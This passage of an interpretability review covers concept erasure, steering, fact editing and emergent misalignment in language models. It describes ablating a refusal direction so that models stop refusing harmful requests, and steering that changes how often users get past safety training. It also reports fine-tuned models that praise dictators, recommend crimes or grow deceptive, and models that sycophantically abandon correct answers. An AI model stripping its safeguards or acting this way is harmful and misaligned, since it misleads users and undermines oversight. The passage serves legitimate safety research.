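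$$S=\big\|\mathrm{proj}_{\mathrm{span}(w_A,w_B)}\,w_{\mathrm{dilemma}}\big\|^2.$$

Here all the directions have length one, so $S$ would be 1 if the dilemma's direction were a combination of $w_A$ and $w_B$, and 0 if it were orthogonal to both.

At the best layer for each pair, $S$ averaged 0.12, so about 88% of the direction lay outside the two relevant foundations. These foundations do contribute, since pairs that the dilemma did not involve gave only 0.04. Using all six foundations instead of two explained little more of the direction. Averaged over every layer, the six accounted for 11% of it.

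Taken at face value, this favours holism, or at least the view that a conflict between two values is more than the two values side by side. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the remainder represents the conflict itself. But he also points out that the dilemmas are little stories while the sentences about single foundations are plain statements, and that much of the remainder probably reflects this difference in style. The foundation directions partly carried over to the stories. In over 90% of pairs, the moral text scored higher than its neutral partner, but the scores as a whole shifted, so the cut-off that had separated moral from neutral statements no longer worked.

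Another of his results suggests that the 90% should not be taken as a measure of how holistic moral concepts are. In a larger OLMo model, he estimated the foundation directions again from scenarios that other researchers had written. The cosine between the two directions for the same foundation was only 0.07 to 0.21. The square of the cosine is the share of one direction that lies along the other, so that share was less than 5% for every foundation. In the same model, the two foundations in a dilemma accounted for 9% of the dilemma's direction. The comparison is rough, because the second set had only five scenarios per foundation and he calculated the directions differently. But if two sets of texts about the same foundation can produce such different directions, we should expect a large remainder even in a model that represents a dilemma simply by combining its parts.

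## Whether a concept can be changed in the activations without changing others

If two sets of texts about the same moral foundation can yield such different directions, anyone editing a model's representation of that foundation has to choose between them. A badly chosen edit changes the model in unintended ways, which is more serious than the wrong readings a badly chosen probe gives. The intervention test is meant to catch such edits. The easiest edit to define precisely is removing a concept altogether.

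### Erasing a concept from activations

Concept erasure means making the smallest edit to activations that stops a classifier from recovering a concept from them. Whether an edit succeeds depends on the type of classifier. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, consider linear classifiers. They say activations "linearly guard" a concept if, for every convex measure of error, no linear predictor does better on average than a constant guess. These measures include the one researchers normally use to train probes.

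Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear predictor of a concept can beat a constant prediction exactly when the activations have the same mean for every value of the concept. Suppose honest and dishonest answers have the same mean activation. A linear predictor's average output is then the same for both groups. Its outputs may vary within each group, but under a convex measure of error, always giving the average output would do at least as well, so the predictor can't beat a constant. If the means differ, adding a small linear term in the direction of the difference to the constant prediction reduces its error.

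The condition can also be written as a covariance. Let $z$ be 1 for a dishonest answer and 0 for an honest one, let $p$ be the share of dishonest answers, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the mean activations of the two groups. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,z)=p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0),$$

so the means are equal exactly when the covariance between activation and label is zero. If an edit multiplies every activation by a matrix and adds a constant, it erases the concept in this sense exactly when the matrix turns this covariance vector into zero.

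Many matrices do that. LEACE, which stands for least-squares concept erasure, is the edit among them that moves the activations least, as measured by mean squared distance:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,(x-\mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of all the activations. The matrix $W$ rescales the centred activations so that they vary equally in all directions. The projection $\Pi$ keeps only the part that lies along the rescaled covariance with the label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result from the original activation.

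For a concept with two values, if the activations have an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the formula simplifies to

$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta,\qquad \delta=\mu_1-\mu_0.$$

The fraction measures how much of the concept is present, using $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ as a probe, and the edit removes that amount along the mean difference $\delta$. This is the same choice of directions for measuring and editing that worked in the two-dimensional example.

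### What erasure leaves behind

Meeting this condition doesn't remove all information about the concept. Suppose that after an edit every honest answer has the value 0 along some direction, while three quarters of the dishonest answers have the value −1 and the rest have the value 3. Both groups average 0, but a classifier that checks whether the value is 0 will identify every dishonest answer. A linear score also remains informative, since a random dishonest answer scores below a random honest one 75% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that linear scores can still be informative when the means are equal if researchers measure success by AUC, which depends on how the scores rank the answers.

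LEACE also equalises the means only over the whole dataset. If lies raise a value by one unit in answers about products and lower it by one unit in answers about programming, and the two topics are equally common, the overall means are equal and LEACE does not change the value. A probe used only on answers about products would still detect the lies. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes guarding a concept globally from guarding it within each group of inputs.

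Correlated concepts cause a different problem. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations as it processed short biographies. A classifier's accuracy at identifying people's professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between how often it recognised women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158. As long as most nurses in the data are women, an edit can't remove all information about gender while preserving all information about profession.

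*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes SPLINCE, an alternative to LEACE that erases one concept while preserving the covariance between the activations and a second label. If the two labels shift the mean activation in the same direction on a dataset, no linear edit can erase one concept and preserve the other, because cancelling one shift also cancels the other. The two concepts might still be separable on a different dataset.

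Belrose and colleagues also used erasure to measure how much language models rely on parts of speech, such as noun and verb. They applied LEACE to each layer in turn, fitting each edit to activations that the earlier edits had changed. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. As a control, they deleted random subspaces with the same number of dimensions, and the error stayed at 0.69, so losing a few dimensions was not enough to cause the increase.

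An older method called SAL also erases parts of speech completely by the linear standard, but it makes a larger edit and raised the error to 3.24. A researcher who had used only SAL would therefore have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech. LEACE's figure is presumably closer to the truth, but even the smallest edit that erases a concept may damage something else.

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it is intractable to hide a concept from every non-linear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. A network could in principle store a concept in encrypted form, unreadable without the key. This limit may not matter much for a linear probe that monitors a model, but the model's later layers are non-linear and may still use the information about the concept that LEACE leaves behind.

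### One refusal direction or several?

The best-known claim that a single direction controls a behaviour is the refusal result mentioned earlier. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported that ablating one direction largely stopped chat models from refusing harmful requests, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones. They described the direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal. Ablating it had little effect on most standard tests of ability, but it lowered scores on TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to tempt models into repeating common misconceptions.

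Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, asked whether a better direction would reduce this side effect. They searched for directions by their effects on the model, including how little each direction changed its answers to harmless requests, instead of averaging activations. In all seven models they tested on TruthfulQA, ablating the new direction lowered the score less than ablating the mean difference did, with an average loss of 3.1 points instead of 5.6. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 without any intervention, 52.8 after ablating the mean difference and 56.7 after ablating the new direction. A good part of the original side effect therefore came from the choice of direction, though some remained in every model.

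Wollschläger and colleagues also found more than one direction that controls refusal. Some of these form a cone, a region in which every direction has the effect. A cone doesn't by itself imply many mechanisms, since a mixture of two directions that each cause refusal may well cause it too. They also show that directions at right angles can still affect each other, so choosing directions this way isn't enough to find separate mechanisms.

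Ablating one direction can change the value along another in a later layer, even when the two are orthogonal. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the next layer adds the first to the second whenever the first is positive. That layer turns $(3,1)$ into $(3,4)$. If we ablate the first coordinate before the layer, the activation becomes $(0,1)$, and the layer leaves it unchanged. The second coordinate ends up at 1 instead of 4, although the ablation didn't change it directly.

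Wollschläger and colleagues call two directions independent if intervening on either one does not affect the other, even through non-linear effects in later layers. They report several refusal directions that meet this standard. This is good evidence against a unique direction for refusal, but weaker evidence about how models normally refuse, because a search for vectors that produce a behaviour could find a mechanism that the model rarely uses by itself.

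In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied different reasons for refusing. A model may decline because a request is dangerous, is too vague to answer, requires abilities the model lacks, or wrongly assumes that the model has a body. They computed a mean-difference direction for each of 11 categories in three models. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were almost orthogonal.

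Steering with any of these 11 directions made the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, with almost the same trade-off between the two, as if they all represented one concept. The manner of refusal differed, such as citing a policy or asking for missing details. But ablating the direction for dangerous requests largely eliminated refusals on safety grounds, while the model still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the requests in the other categories.

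Overlap between the directions can explain part of this. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, adding ten units along one also adds five along the other, so adding enough along either may trigger refusal. Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders and found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and others specific to a topic or style. Steering alone would not have revealed that structure, so a claim about how many refusal concepts a model has should specify the intervention it is based on.

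*Minionese* (2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues found the harmfulness and refusal directions at different tokens, and that prompts suppressing refusal could leave the harmfulness signal in place.

### Truthfulness and sycophancy

A model that answers correctly may still abandon its answer when a user objects. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, examined whether truthfulness and resistance to such pressure can change separately. They asked two small models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, the 817 questions in TruthfulQA. After each answer, the user expressed doubt with phrases such as "are you sure?", and the model answered again. The sycophancy rate, defined as the share of initially correct answers that became incorrect, was 40.7% in Gemma and 51.7% in Llama.

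They trained linear probes to recognise these reversals from several parts of the network. Probes on the activations discussed so far, the running total of the layers, reached 99.6% accuracy in Gemma, but steering along the directions these probes found left Gemma's sycophancy rate at 41.2%. Steering worked better on a small set of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and lowered the rate to 34.4% in Gemma and 25.0% in Llama. Steering the heads in random directions gave rates of 45.1% and 42.7%, so some of Llama's improvement may have come from disturbing the heads in any direction.

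Genadi and colleagues compared steering against sycophancy with steering for truthfulness, using a truthfulness direction from earlier work by Li and colleagues. In Gemma, truthfulness steering made both the first and second answers more accurate but hardly changed the sycophancy rate. Steering against sycophancy lowered that rate and had little effect on the first answers. The two sets of directions had an average cosine similarity of −0.22 and shared about a third of their 32 most informative heads.

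Each intervention had an effect that the other lacked, which is good evidence that knowing the answer and sticking to it are at least partly separable. But the separation is less clean than this suggests. In Gemma, steering against sycophancy raised the accuracy of second answers from 42.6% to 53.6%. The published rates imply that a little over half of this gain came from correcting wrong first answers and the rest from keeping right ones. In Llama, they imply that all of the gain came from keeping right answers. The same procedure therefore seems to have reduced deference in Llama but improved judgement more generally in Gemma.

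Genadi and colleagues didn't test whether their intervention also made the models less willing to agree with users who were right. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested this with a different steering vector in Llama 3 8B. He wrote statements on both sides of 25 topics, such as "cats are better than dogs" and its reverse, or "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round". The prompt cast the model as a friend in a casual conversation and asked whether it agreed. Buchan counted a topic as sycophantic if the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time. Of the seven topics that met this standard, six were matters of opinion and one was a common misconception about sugar. None was a topic that Buchan classed as hard fact, such as the shape of the Earth.

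His steering vector was the mean activation before the model disagreed minus the mean before it agreed. Steering with it reduced agreement by 89% on the sycophantic topics and by 14% on true statements of hard fact, although both had started at about 95%. A vector that targeted only sycophancy would have left agreement with true statements unchanged, while one that simply made the model say no would have reduced both kinds of agreement equally. With a random direction, the gap between the two reductions was 7 points instead of 75.

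A test that used only the false statements about hard facts would not have shown the side effect, because the model already agreed with them less than 6% of the time. The side effect also depended on the prompt. Steering at half strength reduced agreement with true statements by only 3% in the casual setting, but when Buchan removed that setting, agreement fell from 100% to 70%. An intervention that looks precise in one kind of conversation may therefore do much more damage in another.

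The activations distinguished sycophantic agreement from justified agreement. The subspaces for the two kinds overlapped about half as much as those for random divisions of the same data, but the steering vector had almost equal components in both. Buchan concludes that the model's representations may be readable without being writable. His experiment supports this only for the vector he used. He built it by contrasting agreement with disagreement, so one would expect it to affect agreement in general. A vector contrasting sycophantic with justified agreement might do better because it would cancel what they share. The result also comes from one model, because the same steering hardly worked on Mistral 7B.

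### Why steering reverses on some inputs

Averages can also hide cases where steering fails to have its intended effect. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards 36 behaviours, including a preference for immediate rewards and a willingness to manipulate people. For each behaviour, he used 250 multiple-choice questions to compute a vector and another 500 to test it. On average, steering made the intended answer more likely, but it made that answer less likely on about a third of the test questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

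For example, suppose switching to the manipulative answer raises some quantity by one unit in two thirds of the questions and lowers it by one unit in the rest. The mean difference is then an increase of a third of a unit. If the quantity has the same relationship to manipulation in later layers as in the examples, adding the mean difference to the activations makes the model more manipulative on most questions and less manipulative on the others.

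Braun found two geometric measures that predict such failures. One is how well the individual examples agree with the vector. If $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the activations for the two answers to question $i$, and $s$ is the mean of these differences, the measure is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\Delta_i\cdot s}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|s\|}.$$

The other is how far apart the two sets of activations lie along $s$, relative to their spread:

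$$d'=\frac{|m_+-m_-|}{\sqrt{(v_++v_-)/2}},$$

where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average positions of the two sets, and $v_+$ and $v_-$ are their variances. Behaviours with higher values on either measure showed larger effects and fewer reversals.

Individual differences were about twice as long as their mean for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest, whose differences varied so much in direction that they largely cancelled out when averaged. If all the differences for a behaviour had the same length, these ratios would correspond to average cosines with the mean of about 0.5 and below 0.25. So even the easiest behaviours were far from having one direction that fitted every example.

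Braun tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, some with explicit instructions or sample answers, but none solved the problem. Different prompts gave vectors for the same behaviour with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. These vectors performed about equally well on average, and steering still had the opposite of the intended effect on 29 to 43% of test questions. A behaviour that was hard to steer with one kind of prompt was usually hard to steer with the others.

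Braun concludes that a constant vector is often too simple to match how the model represents a behaviour. Another possibility is that some of the datasets combine behaviours that the model treats separately, much as researchers may have grouped different kinds of lie under "deception". Either would make the examples disagree. For the behaviours that were hard to steer, other linear classifiers separated the two answers almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence for a hidden, separable concept. Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations he had used to fit the classifiers, and as noted earlier, a linear probe of this size can fit even random labels on so few examples.

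### How to interpret a side effect

Steering a model towards honesty could make it less helpful for several reasons. The steering direction may be a poor estimate that includes something besides honesty. Honesty and helpfulness may be related in the world, in which case any method of making the answers honest would have the same effect. Or honesty may be an aspect of the model's behaviour that can't be changed in this network without changing helpfulness too.

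A control experiment could tell these apart, using questions on which honesty and helpfulness can vary independently. For example, a model that gives a bread recipe can claim to have baked the loaf or admit that it hasn't, and the recipe can be clear or vague in either case. Researchers would collect equal numbers of all four kinds of answer, then estimate one honesty direction from these balanced examples and others from ordinary, unbalanced ones, using several methods. On new questions, they would adjust the strength of each direction until all increased honesty equally, then compare the changes in helpfulness. Random directions that disturb neutral text as much as the honesty directions do would show how much any such disturbance reduces helpfulness.

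The experiment also needs a standard for how much helpfulness should change. Editors could rewrite the model's dishonest answers to make them honest, changing as little else as possible, and raters who don't know which answers were edited could score the helpfulness of both sets. The rewritten answers would probably be more helpful than the originals for questions about a recalled heater, and about equally helpful for the bread recipe.

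| Explanation of the side effect | With balanced examples and better methods | Compared with the effect of rewriting by hand |
|---|---|---|
| the direction was badly estimated | it shrinks | larger at first, then similar |
| the concepts are related in the world | it stays | similar |
| the concept is an aspect of the model's behaviour | it stays | larger |

A side effect may have more than one explanation. Ablating the refusal direction lowered TruthfulQA scores less when Wollschläger and colleagues used a better direction, which suggests that bad estimation caused part of the loss. The rest could reflect a real relation, because a model that is less ready to refuse may also be less ready to reject a false premise. No experiment has yet compared that remainder with a standard like the rewritten answers. Buchan's side effect probably comes largely from how he chose his examples, but we can't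 tell how much without a balanced vector.

The last row of the table is also harder to establish than the others. A single edit that changes honesty without changing helpfulness shows that the two can be separated on those inputs, but if every edit tried so far has failed, a better one may still exist, perhaps in an untested part of the network. Genadi and colleagues had little success with the running total of Gemma's layers and more with its attention heads. A researcher who had tried only the running total might have concluded that sycophancy could not be changed separately.

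No experiment can measure every possible side effect. Buchan cites work by Li and colleagues (2026) on steering vectors for behaviours with no obvious connection to safety, including sycophancy. Steering with these vectors changed how often users could get round a model's safety training, and the cosine similarity between each vector and the refusal direction predicted the size of the change. Tests of accuracy and politeness alone would not have detected this change.

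## Whether a concept can be changed in the weights without changing others

Steering and ablation affect a model only while a researcher applies them, but an edit to the weights persists in every later conversation, along with any side effects nobody tested for. Single facts are the easiest place to start, because it is fairly clear what changing one means.

### Writing one fact into a layer

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method that can make a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The first half of the block turns the token's activation into a list of numbers $k$. The second half multiplies $k$ by a matrix $W$, and the block adds the result to the token's activation. Meng and colleagues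 treat $W$ as a store in which $k$ is a key that identifies a subject, such as the Space Needle, and $Wk$ is the value the layer retrieves for it.

ROME first finds the subject's key $k_*$ by averaging $k$ over short texts that end with the subject's name. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model complete the sentence with "Paris" but hardly changes how it continues "The Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes the matrix to

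$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*},$$

where $C$ describes how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the retrieved value changes by

$$\hat Wk-Wk=\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_*-Wk_*),$$

so the fraction measures how much of the edit spills over to another subject. Among all the matrices that store the new fact, ROME chooses the one that disturbs the other stored values least, as measured by total squared error.

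Suppose a layer stores values for only two equally common subjects, with the keys $a=(1,0)$ and $b=(0.6,0.8)$ from the earlier example. Then $C^{-1}a$ is $(1,-0.75)$, the same vector as the probe $p$ that responded to concept A but not concept B. ROME's update uses this vector, so editing the first subject leaves the second unchanged. If the update used $a$ instead, the second subject would receive 60% of the change. But if the layer also stores a third equally common subject with the key $(0,1)$, ROME's update to the first subject also affects the other two. The second receives 37% of the change, and the third receives 29% in the opposite direction, because no nonzero vector in two dimensions is perpendicular to both of their keys.

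Meng and colleagues tested ROME on thousands of false facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After nearly every edit, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, and it did the same for 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning, or training the model further on the false fact, lowered that figure to 40.4%. In one example, ROME changed the model's answer about Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine without changing its answer about another physicist, Robert Millikan.

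These results show that one item can be changed nearly alone even when no weight is dedicated to it, because the update generally alters every entry of $W$. Ramsey and colleagues' comparison of Networks A and B didn't include a small change that adds a single item to one network, and ROME comes close to that test. However, ROME edits a fact in only one direction. Changing the model's answer about where the Space Needle is doesn't change its answer about Seattle's most famous landmark.

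### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. They added noise to the subject's name so that the model usually no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activation at one place and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. Restoring the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers had the largest effect, and ROME's edits also generalised best there, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored in those layers.

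Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing where a model stores a fact helps predict which layer to edit. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and edited each one at several layers. At the layer normally used by the editing method ROME, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

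Tracing predicted editing success poorly, partly because ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to predict. But tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained, even with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. This is plausible because every layer adds to the same running total. They conclude that tracing and editing are ways to study different questions, and that tracing may still correctly show where a model carries a fact. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited weights held the fact beforehand. Likewise, if researchers made a model more honest by editing its tenth layer, that would not show that its honesty was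 stored there.

### What an edit should change

If an edit to a model's weights makes it place Paris in Italy, it should place the Louvre there too, and its answer about the population of Poland should stay the same. Whether it should also say that Parisians speak Italian depends on whether the border moved recently or Paris has always been Italian, which the edit doesn't specify. The intervention test therefore has to allow changes that follow from the edit and forbid those that don't.

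Two facts can be logically connected but stored separately. If a database keeps "Paris is in France" and "the Louvre is in France" in separate rows, changing the first makes the second wrong but does not alter it. Unrelated facts can also be stored together, so that changing one alters the other, just as cutting a sentence out of a letter can remove part of a shopping list written on the back. An edit's effect on other facts is evidence that a network's storage is entangled only when those facts are logically unrelated to the one edited.

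In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) used a benchmark called RippleEdits to test whether editing one fact also updates the facts that follow from it and leaves other facts unchanged. One edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then count Prince as Nicholas's sibling and name the same siblings when asked about "Prince Roger Nelson", but it should not change its answer about Prince's mother. They tested three editing methods, including ROME, using only edits that had worked and questions that the model had previously answered correctly. Average accuracy ranged from 38 to 66%.

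In GPT-2, ROME produced the right logical consequences of an edit only 26.5% of the time, and it preserved facts about the same subject that should not have changed only 37.6% of the time. ROME's design probably explains part of the second failure. Its key identifies Prince but not the question about him, so a new value for that key can affect everything the layer retrieves about Prince.

The models could often work out the consequences of a new fact when it was in the prompt, even when editing it into their weights didn't make them do so. When Cohen and colleagues put "Imagine that" and the new fact before a question, LLaMA got 57.2% of the logical consequences right for well-known subjects, compared with 22.0% after ROME. It also preserved 78.0% of the facts that should not have changed, compared with 20.6% after ROME. When ROME failed in LLaMA, the model gave its old answer only about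 a fifth of the time. More often it responded that it didn't know or produced something irrelevant.

### Have newer editors done better?

Later editing methods are better at leaving other facts unchanged, but they still mostly fail to update the facts that follow from an edit. *SUIT* (2025) compares its own method with the recent editor AlphaEdit and with MEMIT, a 2022 successor to ROME, on 100 edits about well-known subjects from RippleEdits.

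| What the question tests | Example | Should the answer change? | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a logical consequence | Who are Nicholas's siblings? | yes | 19% | 21% | 26% |
| a fact about the new brother | What do Prince's siblings do? | yes | 26% | 48% | 50% |
| a question that leads to Prince | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | yes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
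| another name for the subject | Who are Prince Roger Nelson's siblings? | yes | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| other correct answers | Is Tyka Nelson still his sister? | no | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| other facts about the subject | Who is Prince's mother? | no | 22% | 60% | 50% |

The scores can be compared only within one experiment. MEMIT scored 13% here on other names for the subject, but Cohen and colleagues found at least 86.8% on that test for every combination of model and method. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that ordinary language models preserved 41 to 65% of the other facts about a subject, while masked diffusion models preserved 51 to 73%. It warns that these averages come from different subsets of edits, some as small as 18, because the benchmark excludes edits that don't work.

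The errors could come from how networks store facts or from how editing methods change them. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that they come mainly from correlations between representations. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) uses the entanglement of representations to predict ripple effects. ROME's formula shows how such correlations could cause errors, since an edit also affects subjects whose keys resemble the edited subject's.

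Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) present evidence in *RippleBench* that the damage to other knowledge also depends on the method used. They studied unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model, such as biology that could help someone make a weapon. They tested eight unlearning methods on a version of Llama 3 8B, using over 350,000 questions at different distances from the removed topics. All eight did the most damage near the target, and the damage faded with distance in a pattern specific to each method. A given method produced almost the same pattern in three other models. They infer that the pattern comes from the method, though models that learned from similar text might also store related topics in similar ways.

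A model that scores lower after unlearning may still have the knowledge in its weights but no longer use it, in which case a little further training could make the model use it again. To find out, researchers have to retrain the model on related material that doesn't contain the removed facts and test whether it can again answer questions about those facts.

### From insecure code to bad character

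Methods for editing facts can also change moral judgements. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME to moral judgements by treating the words for an action as the subject. Each edit still targets one judgement, whereas honesty is a disposition that covers many statements. To change a disposition, researchers usually fine-tune the model on examples, and the change may spread much further than one would expect from the examples.

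In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The resulting model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented nearly the same code as material for a computer security course, as a control, the misalignment largely disappeared. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause it, and the apparent intention behind them seemed to matter.

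The result has been reproduced in some settings but not in others. When *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, the largest effect was a rise of 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception. The model became less honest even though its training examples contained only code. But Nadaf's own fine-tunes of Qwen2.5 14B, an open model, did not reproduce the effect of the control. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time.

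Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that the effect also occurs with training on subjects other than code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Each set made the model broadly misaligned, while good advice on the same subjects did not. They also trained a reasoning model by rewarding it for wrong answers, without showing it any examples, and for many subjects this made it misaligned too. They suggest that the model already had a representation that training could strengthen.

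### A few directions inside the model

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for that representation by training a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They compared each feature's average activity before and after fine-tuning on bad examples and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. They then steered the model with each of these and selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

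The most effective of the ten features was the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text it was active mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats on prompts that try to get round safety training by giving the model a role to play. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm.

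The feature's activity separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. Some separation was expected, because Wang and colleagues had selected features partly by how much their activity increased in those same misaligned models. Models trained on mixtures of good and bad examples provide better evidence. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, even though those models still scored 0% on the test of misalignment.

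Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, report similar features in four open models. Steering with single features made aligned models misaligned up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned models almost to normal. They searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

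Other work has traced behaviour to single directions without using an autoencoder. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on the same direction for general misalignment. In 2025, Chen and colleagues used persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy, to monitor and steer those traits.

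Some of the structure exists before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards.

Nadaf tested a cause of this kind more directly. He had Qwen2.5 14B process the same answers under two prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Because only the prompts differed, the differences in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. Across four unrelated subjects, these differences lay in much the same small subspace. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad examples while removing this subspace from the activations at every step. The rate of misaligned answers was 0%, compared with 27.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 27.5% when he removed a random subspace of the same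 size instead. Adding the subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026), however, concludes that the effect is brittle and that evidence for consistent internal signs of it is limited.

### Why both sides claim the evidence

Someone who thinks honesty is an aspect of behaviour can point out that training a model on code also changed what it said about dictators, crime and its own conduct. If honesty were a separate part of the model, one would not expect training on code to alter it. A defender of separable features can reply that the training changed a single thing that affects many kinds of behaviour, and that researchers can detect this change before the behaviour appears and partly reverse it.

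The spread might be a reasonable inference, just as a model that learns Paris has moved should infer that the Louvre has moved too. Nadaf describes an account in which the model treats its training examples as evidence about who wrote them. Someone who secretly puts flaws in a customer's code is probably dishonest in other ways, but there is no reason to think so of a teacher who writes the same code for a class. This would explain the result of Betley and colleagues' control, but not why Nadaf failed to reproduce it. In a rival account, training changes directions that happen to affect both the narrow task and unrelated behaviour, which would be a case of entangled storage.

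*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* provides evidence that models can learn a harmful task without becoming generally misaligned if training also penalises changes in their other predictions. This narrow solution had its own direction. But the general solution fitted the training examples better and was less sensitive to small disturbances, which may be why ordinary training produces it. So in these models a trainer can change the narrow habit without changing the broad character, but only by deliberately training for that.

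Wang and colleagues found signs of the same separation between misalignment and writing insecure code when they retrained a model that had become misaligned by learning to write such code. Fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. The same amount of training on good health advice lowered the score to 0.5%, but this model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

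How easily models recover from misalignment may depend on incidental features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* reports that a few good examples seemed to restore a model at once largely because they differed in length from the bad ones. After a correction for length, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

### A concept or a whole character?

Even if a single direction controls emergent misalignment, that direction may combine several concepts, such as dishonesty and cruelty. *Steering at the Source* (2026) computes a persona vector for "evil" from a definition that covers malice, hatred, pleasure in human pain and "using deception and cruelty as tools". This vector represents a kind of person, so it would probably change a model's kindness and respect for the law as well as its honesty.

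Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal actions but not give more false answers. Steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce false answers. This suggests that the main feature for misalignment isn't a feature for dishonesty. The sarcasm feature may not be one either, since a sarcastic false answer isn't necessarily dishonest. Different training data also activated different combinations of the ten features, and no fine-tuned model behaved exactly like a model steered with just one of them. Wang and colleagues seem to have found several partly overlapping characters, none of which corresponds neatly to a word such as "dishonest" or "harmful".

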